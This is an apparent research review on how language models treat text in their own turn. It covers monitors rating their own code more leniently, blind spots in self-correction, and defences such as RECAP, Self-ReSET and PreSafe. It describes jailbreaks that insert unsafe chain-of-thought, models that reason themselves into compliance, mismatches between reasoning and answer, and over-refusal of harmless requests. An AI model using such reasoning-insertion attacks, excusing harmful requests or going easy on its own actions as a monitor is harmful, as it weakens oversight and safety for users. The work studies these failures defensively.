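### What produces the leniency

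The model was most lenient when it had written the action and the action also appeared in its own turn. Either condition alone had much less effect.

| Who wrote the code | Code in a user's message | Code in the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|
| The model rating it | Little sign of leniency | Clearly more favorable ratings |
| Another model | The baseline for comparison | Usually little change |

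When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a monitor only on other models' code would therefore overestimate the monitor's reliability.

This is good evidence for the authorship explanation. If approval simply tends to follow any answer in the assistant's turn, another model's patch should benefit as much as the model's own. The result also differs from Wang and colleagues' finding that models followed inserted opinions about as readily after another model had reworded them. However, another model's patch may differ in how it fixes the bug as well as in style, and the rating model may be less likely to defend an approach it would not have chosen, whoever appears to have written it. Rewriting a model's own patch in a different style, without changing what the program does, would separate the effect of style from the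 effect of approach.

The baseline changed the label but also removed the action from the conversation that had produced it. The instructions and reasons that led to a bad patch may make it look sensible. A second reader in the online discussion raised this possibility and asked whether seeing the same code twice had a separate effect.

When code was in a user's message, telling the model who had written it made almost no difference to the model's rating. The average typically varied by no more than half a point out of ten, whether the message attributed the code to the model, to another model or to nobody. A model's leniency evidently depends on where the text appears and how closely it resembles what the model would write.

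That fits poorly with the commitment explanation. Khullar and colleagues describe the earlier answer as a kind of commitment, but they never varied whether the model had a choice. An earlier report on the same bias, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, comes closer to doing so. Models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. Dissonance theory predicts little or no leniency after a forced click.

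The bias is not universal. In a test on essays that the rating models had not written, seven of the ten models rated an essay as more harmful when it appeared to be their own. The average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

For monitoring, the remedy is simple. Copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating avoids most of the problem.

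### Errors that models correct only for other people

Rating an action is one way to judge it, and correcting a mistake without being asked is another. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, then checked whether the model reached the right final answer. The errors ranged from a wrong sum that a child could spot to real mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Tsui measured the gap as follows:

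blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own answer rather than the user's message. A model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of the same errors in its own answer would have a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without a chain of thought, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 run without reasoning. The models were able to correct many of the errors they missed in their own answers, since they corrected the same errors when the user made them.

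Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. It also brought several models close to the accuracy of their reasoning counterparts, as the table shows for errors in their own answers.

| Model without reasoning | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after "Wait" (%) | Accuracy of reasoning counterpart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
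| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's. Tsui traces this to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the typical trace contains between 30 and 170 of them. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, the model's blind spot shrank by 76%, even though few of the traces were about mathematics.

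Ordinary continuation could explain much of the gap. A user who writes that one plus one is three invites a reply. An assistant that has just given its answer usually stops, as the model did in Tsui's example, but stopping doesn't show that it stands by the answer. Moving the error also changed whose turn it was, so Tsui limits the claim to the text's role in the conversation and doesn't extend it to authorship.

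The effect is also smaller for mistakes that models make by themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors. That is a minimum for how many they could have caught, but most of the rest may have been too hard for them to catch.

#### The same claim under different labels

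In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) removed one of these differences by asking the model to check its reasoning in every condition. They planted a wrong step in the model's reasoning and, in some conditions, repeated the identical claim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly said the claim was wrong.

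The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. Repeating the claim under an outside label significantly raised the rate at which models rejected it in 10 of the combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 16.7% of the time when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, and 70.0% when it also appeared as a memory entry.

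Repetition alone explains little of this effect. Repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Setting the claim apart with neutral markers raised it by 23.3 points, and the memory label added another 30. Almost nothing but the label differs between those last two conditions, so the result favors authorship over context as the explanation.

But the effect varied as much among outside labels as it did between outside labels and the model's own. On Llama 3.3 70B, the arithmetic claim gained 86.7 points when labeled as a memory entry and 3.3 when labeled as a tool's output. The two gains should have been about equal if it mattered only that someone else had made the claim.

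Final answers also changed little. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, so the label mostly affected whether they named the error. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has trouble treating a line of its own reasoning as a separate claim it can reject. On this view, the model isn't defending the line, so commitment again explains little of the effect.

The reasoning models in the study had less room to improve. GPT-OSS 20B already rejected the claim 76.7% of the time with no outside label, and no label improved that significantly. DeepSeek-R1 rejected it every time under every label. However, these errors were inserted, and reasoning models may do worse with errors they make themselves. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B flagged flaws in its own reasoning 17.3% of the time and flaws in another model's reasoning 44.1% of the time.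 Authorship may not be the reason for the gap, because the two sets of reasoning contained different mistakes and a model is likely to have trouble seeing the kind of mistake it makes.

### Changing an answer after advice

A model also responds to what people and other models tell it, and this influence is sometimes stronger than consistency pressure. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured both influences in one experiment.

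In one experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that does not write out a chain of thought, chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received a message about a fictitious second model that had answered the same question, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The second model's answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it, or was hidden. Gemma then gave a final answer.

The researchers could erase Gemma's first answer, which is impossible to do with people. They left it in the conversation in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

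| | First answer visible: answers changed (%) | First answer hidden: answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice together | 13.1 | 32.5 |
| Opposing advice only | 39.2 | 85.0 |

With its answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed its answer. When the answer was hidden, some of the changes were only noise from random sampling. A model that gives one of two answers 80% of the time will, by chance, give different answers in 32% of repeated attempts. But showing Gemma its answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase was unjustified because the answer contained no new information about the city.

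Gemma was not just copying its first answer. On a task so easy that Gemma was always right, the researchers replaced that answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers.

When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference. The context explanation predicts that a visible answer should still influence the model somewhat, so this result is among the clearest evidence for the authorship explanation. It seems to conflict with the finding by Khullar and colleagues that stated authorship hardly matters. The two results are compatible if a model treats text in its own turn as its own by default, and a statement about authorship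 can override that default but can't make the model treat text in a user's message as its own.

#### How much the advice should have counted

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. If p is the model's confidence in its first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, then after the adviser disagrees, confidence should become:

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

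Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, on average. In this example, a fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma had close to the right effect, at 1.1 times the ideal.

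The clearest case is an adviser who is right 50% of the time. With two options, this advice is no better than a coin toss, so the formula leaves confidence unchanged. But when Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. With an adviser who was right 70% of the time, the threshold was 96%.

Gemma still overreacted to opposing advice when it could see its own answer. After subtracting the extra confidence that came from seeing the answer, the researchers found that Gemma gave opposing advice twice the weight it should have. The extra confidence largely offset this overreaction. When Gemma received opposing advice, its final confidence was 0.30 too low with its answer hidden, but only 0.09 too high with its answer visible.

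Pressure toward consistency therefore has limits. When Gemma could see its first answer, it never changed that answer without advice, but it did so about four times in ten after one dissenting opinion from a stranger. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential, or sycophantic. But ordinary sycophancy should also make a model overvalue agreement, and Gemma did not.

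GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview, both from 2024, also changed their answers less often when they could see their first ones. GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice too, but the researchers couldn't check this for o1-preview because OpenAI did not give access to the probabilities they needed. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, by Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, tested 19 models for a related bias, in which people remember or rate the option they chose more favorably than the one they rejected.

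#### Confidence and standing by an answer

A model's confidence in its first answer affected whether it gave way. But Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence a model states in words is a rather poor guide to whether it is right. Models answered a question and said how sure they were. They learned only afterwards that they could either give the answer to a user or say "I don't know".

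Stated confidence predicted that later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. In the four models without reasoning, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the decision than for correctness, depending on the model and the questions. Four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, showed the same pattern. The probabilities that the non-reasoning models assigned to their answers did not predict the decision better than correctness overall, and they predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

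In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran also found that changing the model's internal state along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often it withheld its answer. So how ready a model already is to stand by an answer it has given depends partly on things other than whether the answer is right. Kumaran uses "commitment" in the title to mean only this readiness. Every answer in the study was the model's own, and no condition varied how freely the model had chosen it, so the finding is compatible with all three explanations of self-consistency pressure.

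## Training models to override flawed reasoning

A warning or a phrase of doubt can make a model reconsider earlier text, but only in the conversation where it appears. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (first posted October 2025, revised August 2026), Peng, Chen and colleagues tried to make the habit permanent through training. Their method, RECAP, starts a model's chain of thought with flawed reasoning and rewards the model for reaching a good answer anyway. Success would not by itself favor one explanation of self-consistency pressure, because practice at changing course could weaken either a habit of continuing any text or a habit of standing by the model's own text.

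### Borrowed reasoning

Peng and colleagues first measured how much one model's reasoning changes another model's answers. They used the R1-Distill models and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a separately trained reasoning model from 2025. For each harmful request in StrongREJECT, they took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning, put them at the start of another model's reasoning, and let that model continue. GPT-4o judged only the final answers. The table gives safety scores, the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

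| Model continuing the reasoning | Nothing inserted | Reasoning from the 1.5B model | Reasoning from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

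Reasoning from the 1.5B model, the least safe of the six, cut the scores of the other four R1-Distill models by an average of 36.4% in relative terms, or 21.3 percentage points. Reasoning from the 32B model raised the scores of the four smaller R1-Distill models by a reported average of 91.7%, but most of that average comes from the 1.5B model, whose score rose 265%, from 14.0 to 51.1. The other three gained about 34% on average, and the 14B model gained only 2%.

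When models continued another model's reasoning, their scores consistently moved toward that donor model's own score, closing between 23% and 93% of the gap. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had been safer than the 32B model, so continuing the larger model's reasoning made it less safe. Inserting a model's own reasoning changed its score by about two points at most, so the insertion itself did little harm.

The context explanation predicts this pattern, because reasoning that usually leads to a harmful answer makes any model that continues it more likely to give one. The inserted text was always inside the reasoning block, so the experiment cannot show whether the model's own reasoning tag added to the effect.

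Inserted reasoning can also make a model more cautious. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the 32B model gave helpful answers 97.2% of the time, but only 88.0% when given reasoning from the more cautious Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In mathematics, reasoning from the 1.5B model lowered the 32B model's accuracy from 89.8% to 82.8%. Reasoning from the 32B model raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.2%, which is higher than the 32B model's own score, so the inserted text may already have contained much of the solution.

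### How RECAP works

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several complete attempts (rollouts) at a prompt, and a program gives each one a score (the reward). Training then makes the tokens in higher-scoring rollouts more likely and those in lower-scoring ones less likely, without giving the model a reference answer to copy.

RECAP adds inserted reasoning to this procedure:

1. For each harmful training prompt, a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model with weak safety training writes five chains of thought, and a classifier helps select an unsafe one. For harmless prompts that sound dangerous, an overcautious version of the same model writes reasoning that leans toward refusal.
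2. The first 500 words go at the start of the trained model's reasoning on half of these prompts. The other half have no insertion.
3. The trained model continues each prompt 16 times, finishing the reasoning and writing an answer.
4. Other models score only the final answer, for safety if the request was harmful and for helpfulness if it was harmless.
5. The update changes the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, and skips the inserted ones.

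Skipping the inserted tokens matters because a rewarded rollout would otherwise also teach the model to write the unsafe opening.

Each rollout i has a reward Rᵢ, and its advantage is how far that reward lies above or below the average for the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

In simplified form, training maximizes:

J = average over rollouts i and tokens t > ℓ of min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) Aᵢ]

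Here ℓ is the length of the inserted text, and ρᵢₜ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. In the second term, the clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.28, which limits the gain from changing the token's probability in a single update.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 rollouts recover from the unsafe opening and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each recovery has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 did equally well, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The real safety rewards were continuous, so exact ties were rarer. The insertions may help partly because a model that already refuses most plain harmful requests produces few failures to learn from, and an unsafe opening produces many more.

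RECAP also supplies text in which a harmful beginning leads to a refusal, which is rare in ordinary writing. In the two-writer example, making such text more common reduced the influence of a compliant opening.

### Results on the 8B and 14B models

Peng and colleagues trained the R1-Distill Llama 8B and Qwen 14B models on 5,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were harmful, 1,000 were harmless but sounded dangerous, and 3,000 were mathematics problems with no inserted reasoning. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same prompts with ordinary reinforcement learning, without inserting reasoning into any of them. The table shows the results for the 8B model. WildJailbreak and FORTRESS are collections of requests that disguise a harmful purpose.

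| Test | Original (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | RECAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT with unsafe reasoning inserted | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Safe answers, WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Safe answers, FORTRESS | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| Helpful answers, XSTest | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Helpful answers, harmless part of FORTRESS | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
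| Correct answers, MATH-500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did almost as well as RECAP on plain harmful requests. RECAP did better when someone else had begun the model's reasoning, and also on disguised requests, where no reasoning was inserted at test time. With inserted reasoning, the 14B model's safety score was 49.2% originally, 80.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 98.1% after RECAP.

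Ordinary reinforcement learning also made the 8B model refuse more harmless requests, but RECAP did not. On the 14B model, however, both kinds of training gave the same score on XSTest, slightly above the original model's.

The unsafe reasoning in the tests came from a close relative of the model that wrote the training insertions, so RECAP might have taught the models to recognize one model family's style. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with insertions from a small Llama model instead. Qwen3-4B then gave safe answers to 99.7% of requests under inserted reasoning from the 1.5B R1-Distill model, compared with 80.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain doesn't seem to be an artifact of the automated judges either. Human raters who read 250 answers judged 92.8% safe after RECAP and 82.0% after ordinary training.

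The 8B model trained with RECAP still gave unsafe answers 12% to 21% of the time under five attacks not used in training, compared with 29% to 48% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

#### Share, length and source of the insertions

In separate runs on the 8B model, Peng and colleagues inserted reasoning only for harmful prompts and varied the share of those prompts that received it. With insertions on a quarter of them, safety under inserted reasoning was already 95.2%. Safety on WildJailbreak peaked at 85.8% when the share was three quarters, then fell to 80.4% when every harmful prompt had an insertion. Helpfulness on XSTest fell steadily, from 96.0% at a quarter to 89.8% at the full share. The researchers think a model trained only on insertions gets no practice starting safe reasoning by itself, and they chose one half as a compromise.

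Longer insertions helped up to a point. Safety on WildJailbreak rose from 73.9% with 100-word insertions to 83.7% with 500-word insertions, and was 80.6% with 700-word insertions. Small differences between these runs mean little, because the model trained without insertions scored 69.2% on WildJailbreak in one comparison and 63.4% in another.

The source of the insertions had a much larger effect. Training on unsafe openings gave 89.5% safety on WildJailbreak, compared with 63.4% for training without insertions and 33.9% for training on safe openings. A model given good reasoning to start from can earn its reward by following it, so it does not learn to produce good reasoning itself or to recover from bad reasoning.

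### Has the model learned to revise?

Peng and colleagues describe RECAP as teaching models to override flawed reasoning, but one of their tests suggests a different explanation. They replaced the whole chain of thought with unsafe text and made the model answer without reasoning further. The 8B model still gave safe answers to 98.1% of harmful requests and the 14B model to 96.5%, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

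These models could not have revised their reasoning, because they wrote none. Their answers had apparently stopped depending on it, at least for harmful requests. This protects well against an attacker who controls the chain of thought, but anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning learns less about its answer. Ye feared that heavy training against attacks would have this drawback.

On WildJailbreak, with nothing inserted, the RECAP model questioned its own reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When it first questioned its reasoning after an unsafe insertion, it did so in the first quarter of its own reasoning 31% of the time and in the last quarter 12% of the time, so it was not just reacting to the end of the insertion. When the researchers told the model to start its reasoning over and inserted unsafe text again, for three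 rounds in all, safety fell only from 98.7% to 97.4%, compared with a fall from 79.2% to 69.7% after ordinary training.

This ability may not extend beyond safety. The inserted reasoning always concerned a request that was harmful or sounded harmful, so the model may have learned to react to harm instead of to bad reasoning. The harmless training prompts are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because on those prompts the model had to override an opening that leaned toward refusal. But a model could pass both kinds of test by ignoring the opening and judging the user's request directly, without ever finding a flaw in an argument.

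Tests on neutral material would be more informative. Peng and colleagues left to future work the question of whether RECAP models recover from wrong steps in mathematics. They note that many different lines of reasoning can lead to a right or a wrong solution, which makes it hard to choose useful flawed examples. They also did not test harmless preferences, on which Claude Opus 4.5 followed inserted reasoning about half the time.

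#### Unsafe reasoning with a safe answer

RECAP rewards only the answer, which may leave the reasoning as unsafe as before. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured the share of outputs in which only the reasoning or only the answer was safe. They counted reasoning as safe if a classifier found it harmless overall, or if at least one sentence both recognized the harm and used that as a reason to stop or change direction.

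On StrongREJECT, inserting unsafe reasoning raised the share of outputs whose reasoning and answer disagreed on four of the five models tested. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this share rose from 2.6% to 33.2%. Safe reasoning fell from 90.7% to 53.4% of outputs, while safe answers fell only from 99.4% to 87.9%. On two models with weak safety training, the reasoning and the answer disagreed in about a quarter of outputs even when nothing was inserted.

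Zhou and colleagues call this deceptive safety alignment, but a mismatch does not require deception. A model may reconsider when it starts its answer, as the models in the FAR.AI prefill study seemed to do. Zhou and colleagues also found that the internal states of three models separated harmful from harmless requests more clearly at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning. They attribute this difference to rewarding only answers, but in that analysis they did not compare the same model under two kinds of reward.

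Their own method, SARA, keeps RECAP's insertions but also rewards the model for recognizing harm in its reasoning. This should make the reasoning and the answer agree more often. But it could also teach the model to write whatever sentence the judge rewards, so agreement alone would not prove that the answer depends on the reasoning.

### Recovery from the model's own mistakes

RECAP trains a model on another model's flawed reasoning, but a deployed model mostly has to recover from its own. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on their own failures. A second model checks the trained model's reasoning token by token. When the reasoning becomes unsafe, the program stores the part before the first unsafe token. The trained model later restarts from that point, and its reward depends on the final answer, as in RECAP.

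The researchers also trained their own RECAP models for comparison. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak.

| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

RECAP helped much less here than in the study by Peng and colleagues, which found a gain of about 10 points on the smaller Qwen3-4B. It did not help at all on Qwen3-8B, the model with the strongest reasoning. The comparison may be unfair to RECAP, since a rival group built this version and used different training prompts. The benefit for stronger models is therefore uncertain.

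A harder test by Zhang and colleagues helps show whether RECAP teaches models to revise their reasoning. They inserted reasoning that introduced a harmful purpose gradually and made it look less serious than it was. After RECAP, the 7B and 8B models gave safe answers 2.0% and 10.5% of the time. After Self-ReSET, they did so 23.5% and 37.0% of the time, which still meant failing in most cases. RECAP's near-perfect scores evidently depend on the inserted reasoning being recognizably unsafe, since a model that had learned to check any line of reasoning should have done better.

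Training on a model's own failures may work better because the text has a familiar style, which would fit the authorship explanation. It may also work better because those failures are the ones the model is most likely to repeat, and they change as the model improves. The comparison cannot separate the effect of style from the effect of the kind of mistake.

#### Inserted errors are not like natural ones

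Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating them in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on multiplication and 4-by-4 Sudoku. A program put errors into a fifth of the worked solutions, each followed by a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. The researchers used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, and trained the models to imitate the admission and the correction but not the error itself.

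The models learned to detect the program's errors but often missed natural ones, made by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, one model detected 94% of the program's errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, another detected 83% and 20%. A model specialized in mathematics did best, detecting 78% of natural multiplication errors but correcting only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it often repeated the same wrong step, even after flagging a mistake.

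The inserted errors resembled natural ones. In the multiplication task, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 inserted errors for each natural error and found an exact match at least 95% of the time. The same wrong step was thus easy to catch where a program had inserted it at random but hard to catch where a model had been inclined to make it. This supports the earlier suspicion that models persist in their own errors largely because those errors fall where the model's knowledge is weak. There, the wrong step is still the most likely next step, regardless of who wrote it first.

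*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason to be careful with style. A preview version of QwQ-32B recovered from errors less well when it continued reasoning in an unfamiliar style, while DeepSeek-R1 recovered well whatever the source of the reasoning. The QwQ result suggests that unfamiliar text doesn't always have less influence on a model, since less influence should have made the text easier to abandon. QwQ's training may have tied its ability to correct itself to the format of its own reasoning.

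#### Revision in mathematics

Reinforcement learning can also help models recover from flawed reasoning in tasks unrelated to safety. Kumar and colleagues (2024) used it to train models to correct their own errors, and found that training on fixed examples from other sources prepared a model poorly for its own errors. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) adds training on individual steps, in which the model learns to prefer correcting a wrong step over missing the error and taking another wrong step.

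The nearest equivalent to RECAP in mathematics is *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. It uses rare failed attempts at problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly always solves. Each rollout continues a failed attempt from a point where the model still succeeds about half the time. With success probability p and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 1/2, so the model learns the most from these rollouts.

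This raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the full training set reached only 40.9%. A second round using new failures from the improved model raised accuracy further. Because the material is mathematics, the gain can't come from a learned reaction to harmful content.

However, the model that recovered better from flawed reasoning benefited less than the other models when started on correct reasoning, because it was more inclined to abandon earlier reasoning whether it was right or wrong. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) mentions a related problem with ReVISE, a method that trains a model to check its own work, in which repeated refinement sometimes made the output worse. Training can evidently make a model follow earlier text less, but it is harder to limit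 this effect to text that is wrong.

### Reasoning about safety rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, teaches a model to produce good reasoning from the beginning rather than to repair bad reasoning halfway through. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it as training a model to identify the safety rules that apply to a request and reason about them before answering. The training examples can come from the model itself or from a stronger one.

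*STAR-1* (2025) is an open version. It sorts requests into eight categories of harm. Each category has a written policy, based on AI companies' published rules, that states an objective and how to respond. Its 1,000 training examples show a model reasoning about these policies.

In experiments by Peng and colleagues, supervised training on STAR-1 raised the 8B model's safety under inserted reasoning from 45.1% to 59.4%, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 79.2%. The supervised training also lowered helpfulness on XSTest from 90.4% to 78.4%. OpenAI's version of deliberative alignment also uses reinforcement learning and far more resources, so these results are not a fair test of the method as a whole.

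GPT-OSS, which OpenAI trained to reason about its rules, did much better in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The 20-billion-parameter version answered 98.7% of StrongREJECT requests safely after unsafe reasoning, and its reasoning and answers disagreed in only 1.6% of cases. But text that imitates the model's rule-checking reasoning defeats it far more often, so this protection depends partly on attackers not knowing what that reasoning looks like.

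### Models that argue themselves into complying

A model can produce flawed reasoning on its own and follow it to a harmful answer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models that developers had made by training chat models on mathematics, programming and similar subjects. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, the original chat models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time.

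In 20% to 60% of the harmful outputs, the chain of thought contained a sentence that excused the request. For example, the model might assume that the user worked in security or wanted material for a story, though the user had not said so. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also identified the request as harmful. When asked directly, the models classified such requests as unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy.

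Yong and Bach then tested whether the excuses changed the internal state of one of the models, s1.1-7B. They found one direction in that state that tracked compliance and another that tracked the request's perceived harmfulness. For each of 102 excuses, they regenerated the sentence from the same point in the reasoning until it no longer contained an excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm score by 2.9. The replacements changed each score by 0.2 or less. Raising the harm score after an excuse brought back refusals.

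*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and also found that excuses were the main problem. DeepSeek-R1 had first recognized the risk in its reasoning for 93.7% of its unsafe answers. In 57% of those cases, it decided that adding a warning would be enough, and in 41% it reinterpreted the request as innocent.

The commitment explanation doesn't easily explain these results. A model that held to its first stated position would refuse a request after writing that it was harmful. Instead, a later sentence outweighed an earlier one, which fits the finding from escalating conversations that the most recent text matters most. However, the figures cover only harmful answers, not how often recognizing the harm led to a refusal, so an early judgment may still help in many other cases.

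#### Remedies

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with as few as 50 safety examples from STAR-1 mixed into its 1,000 science and mathematics problems. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did no worse on reasoning tests. But about 37% of its safe outputs still contained an excuse in the chain of thought. The training mostly made the model less likely to act on its excuses.

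Mao and colleagues tried two ways of repairing a model's reasoning. In one, the model rewrites the flawed part of its reasoning and trains on the result. In the other, it keeps the flawed reasoning, adds a check that corrects it, and trains only on the check and the final answer. On Qwen3-32B, rewriting cut the average attack success rate over five tests from 39.8% to 6.1%, and adding a check cut it to 9.9%. Accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about one and two points, respectively.

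The second method closely resembles the error injection that failed for Wu and colleagues, since both train a model on the correction but not on the mistake. Mao and colleagues may have gotten a better result because they used flaws from the model's own reasoning instead of errors generated by a program. Refusing is also an easier correction than getting a multiplication right.

### Deciding before reasoning begins

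If a model's own reasoning can lead it to comply with a harmful request, it might be safer for the model to decide whether to comply before it reasons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that three R1-Distill models were much safer when made to answer without reasoning. Struppek and colleagues had seen the same with DeepSeek-R1.

Their method, PreSafe, starts by recording which requests a safe model refuses. This can be the same model with its reasoning switched off. A small classifier learns to predict these refusals and gives every training request a probability of refusal. While the reasoning model trains, a temporary extra component tries to predict that probability from the model's internal state before any reasoning begins. The two parts of the training combine as:

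total loss = (error in imitating good responses) + λ × (error in predicting the probability of refusal)

The weight λ controls how much the second part counts. To reduce that error, the model must represent the safety decision clearly by the end of the user's request. It also learns to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason only about the rest. People use the model without the extra component.

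PreSafe reduced the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 26–67% to 2.9–7.1% across six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. On WildJailbreak, 14.0% to 24.8% of attacks still succeeded. The models refused 7% to 14% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 4% to 17% before training. Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the prediction of refusals, without which the 7B model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 53.6% instead of 18.8%.

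PreSafe avoids the need for recovery, because a model that refuses at once has no flawed reasoning to override. But none of the reported attacks wrote into the chain of thought. An attacker who does so skips the point at which the model would refuse, and Kwon found that a model can comply after a prefill even though its internal state at the end of the request clearly indicates harm. PreSafe strengthens that kind of signal, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it would withstand a prefill.
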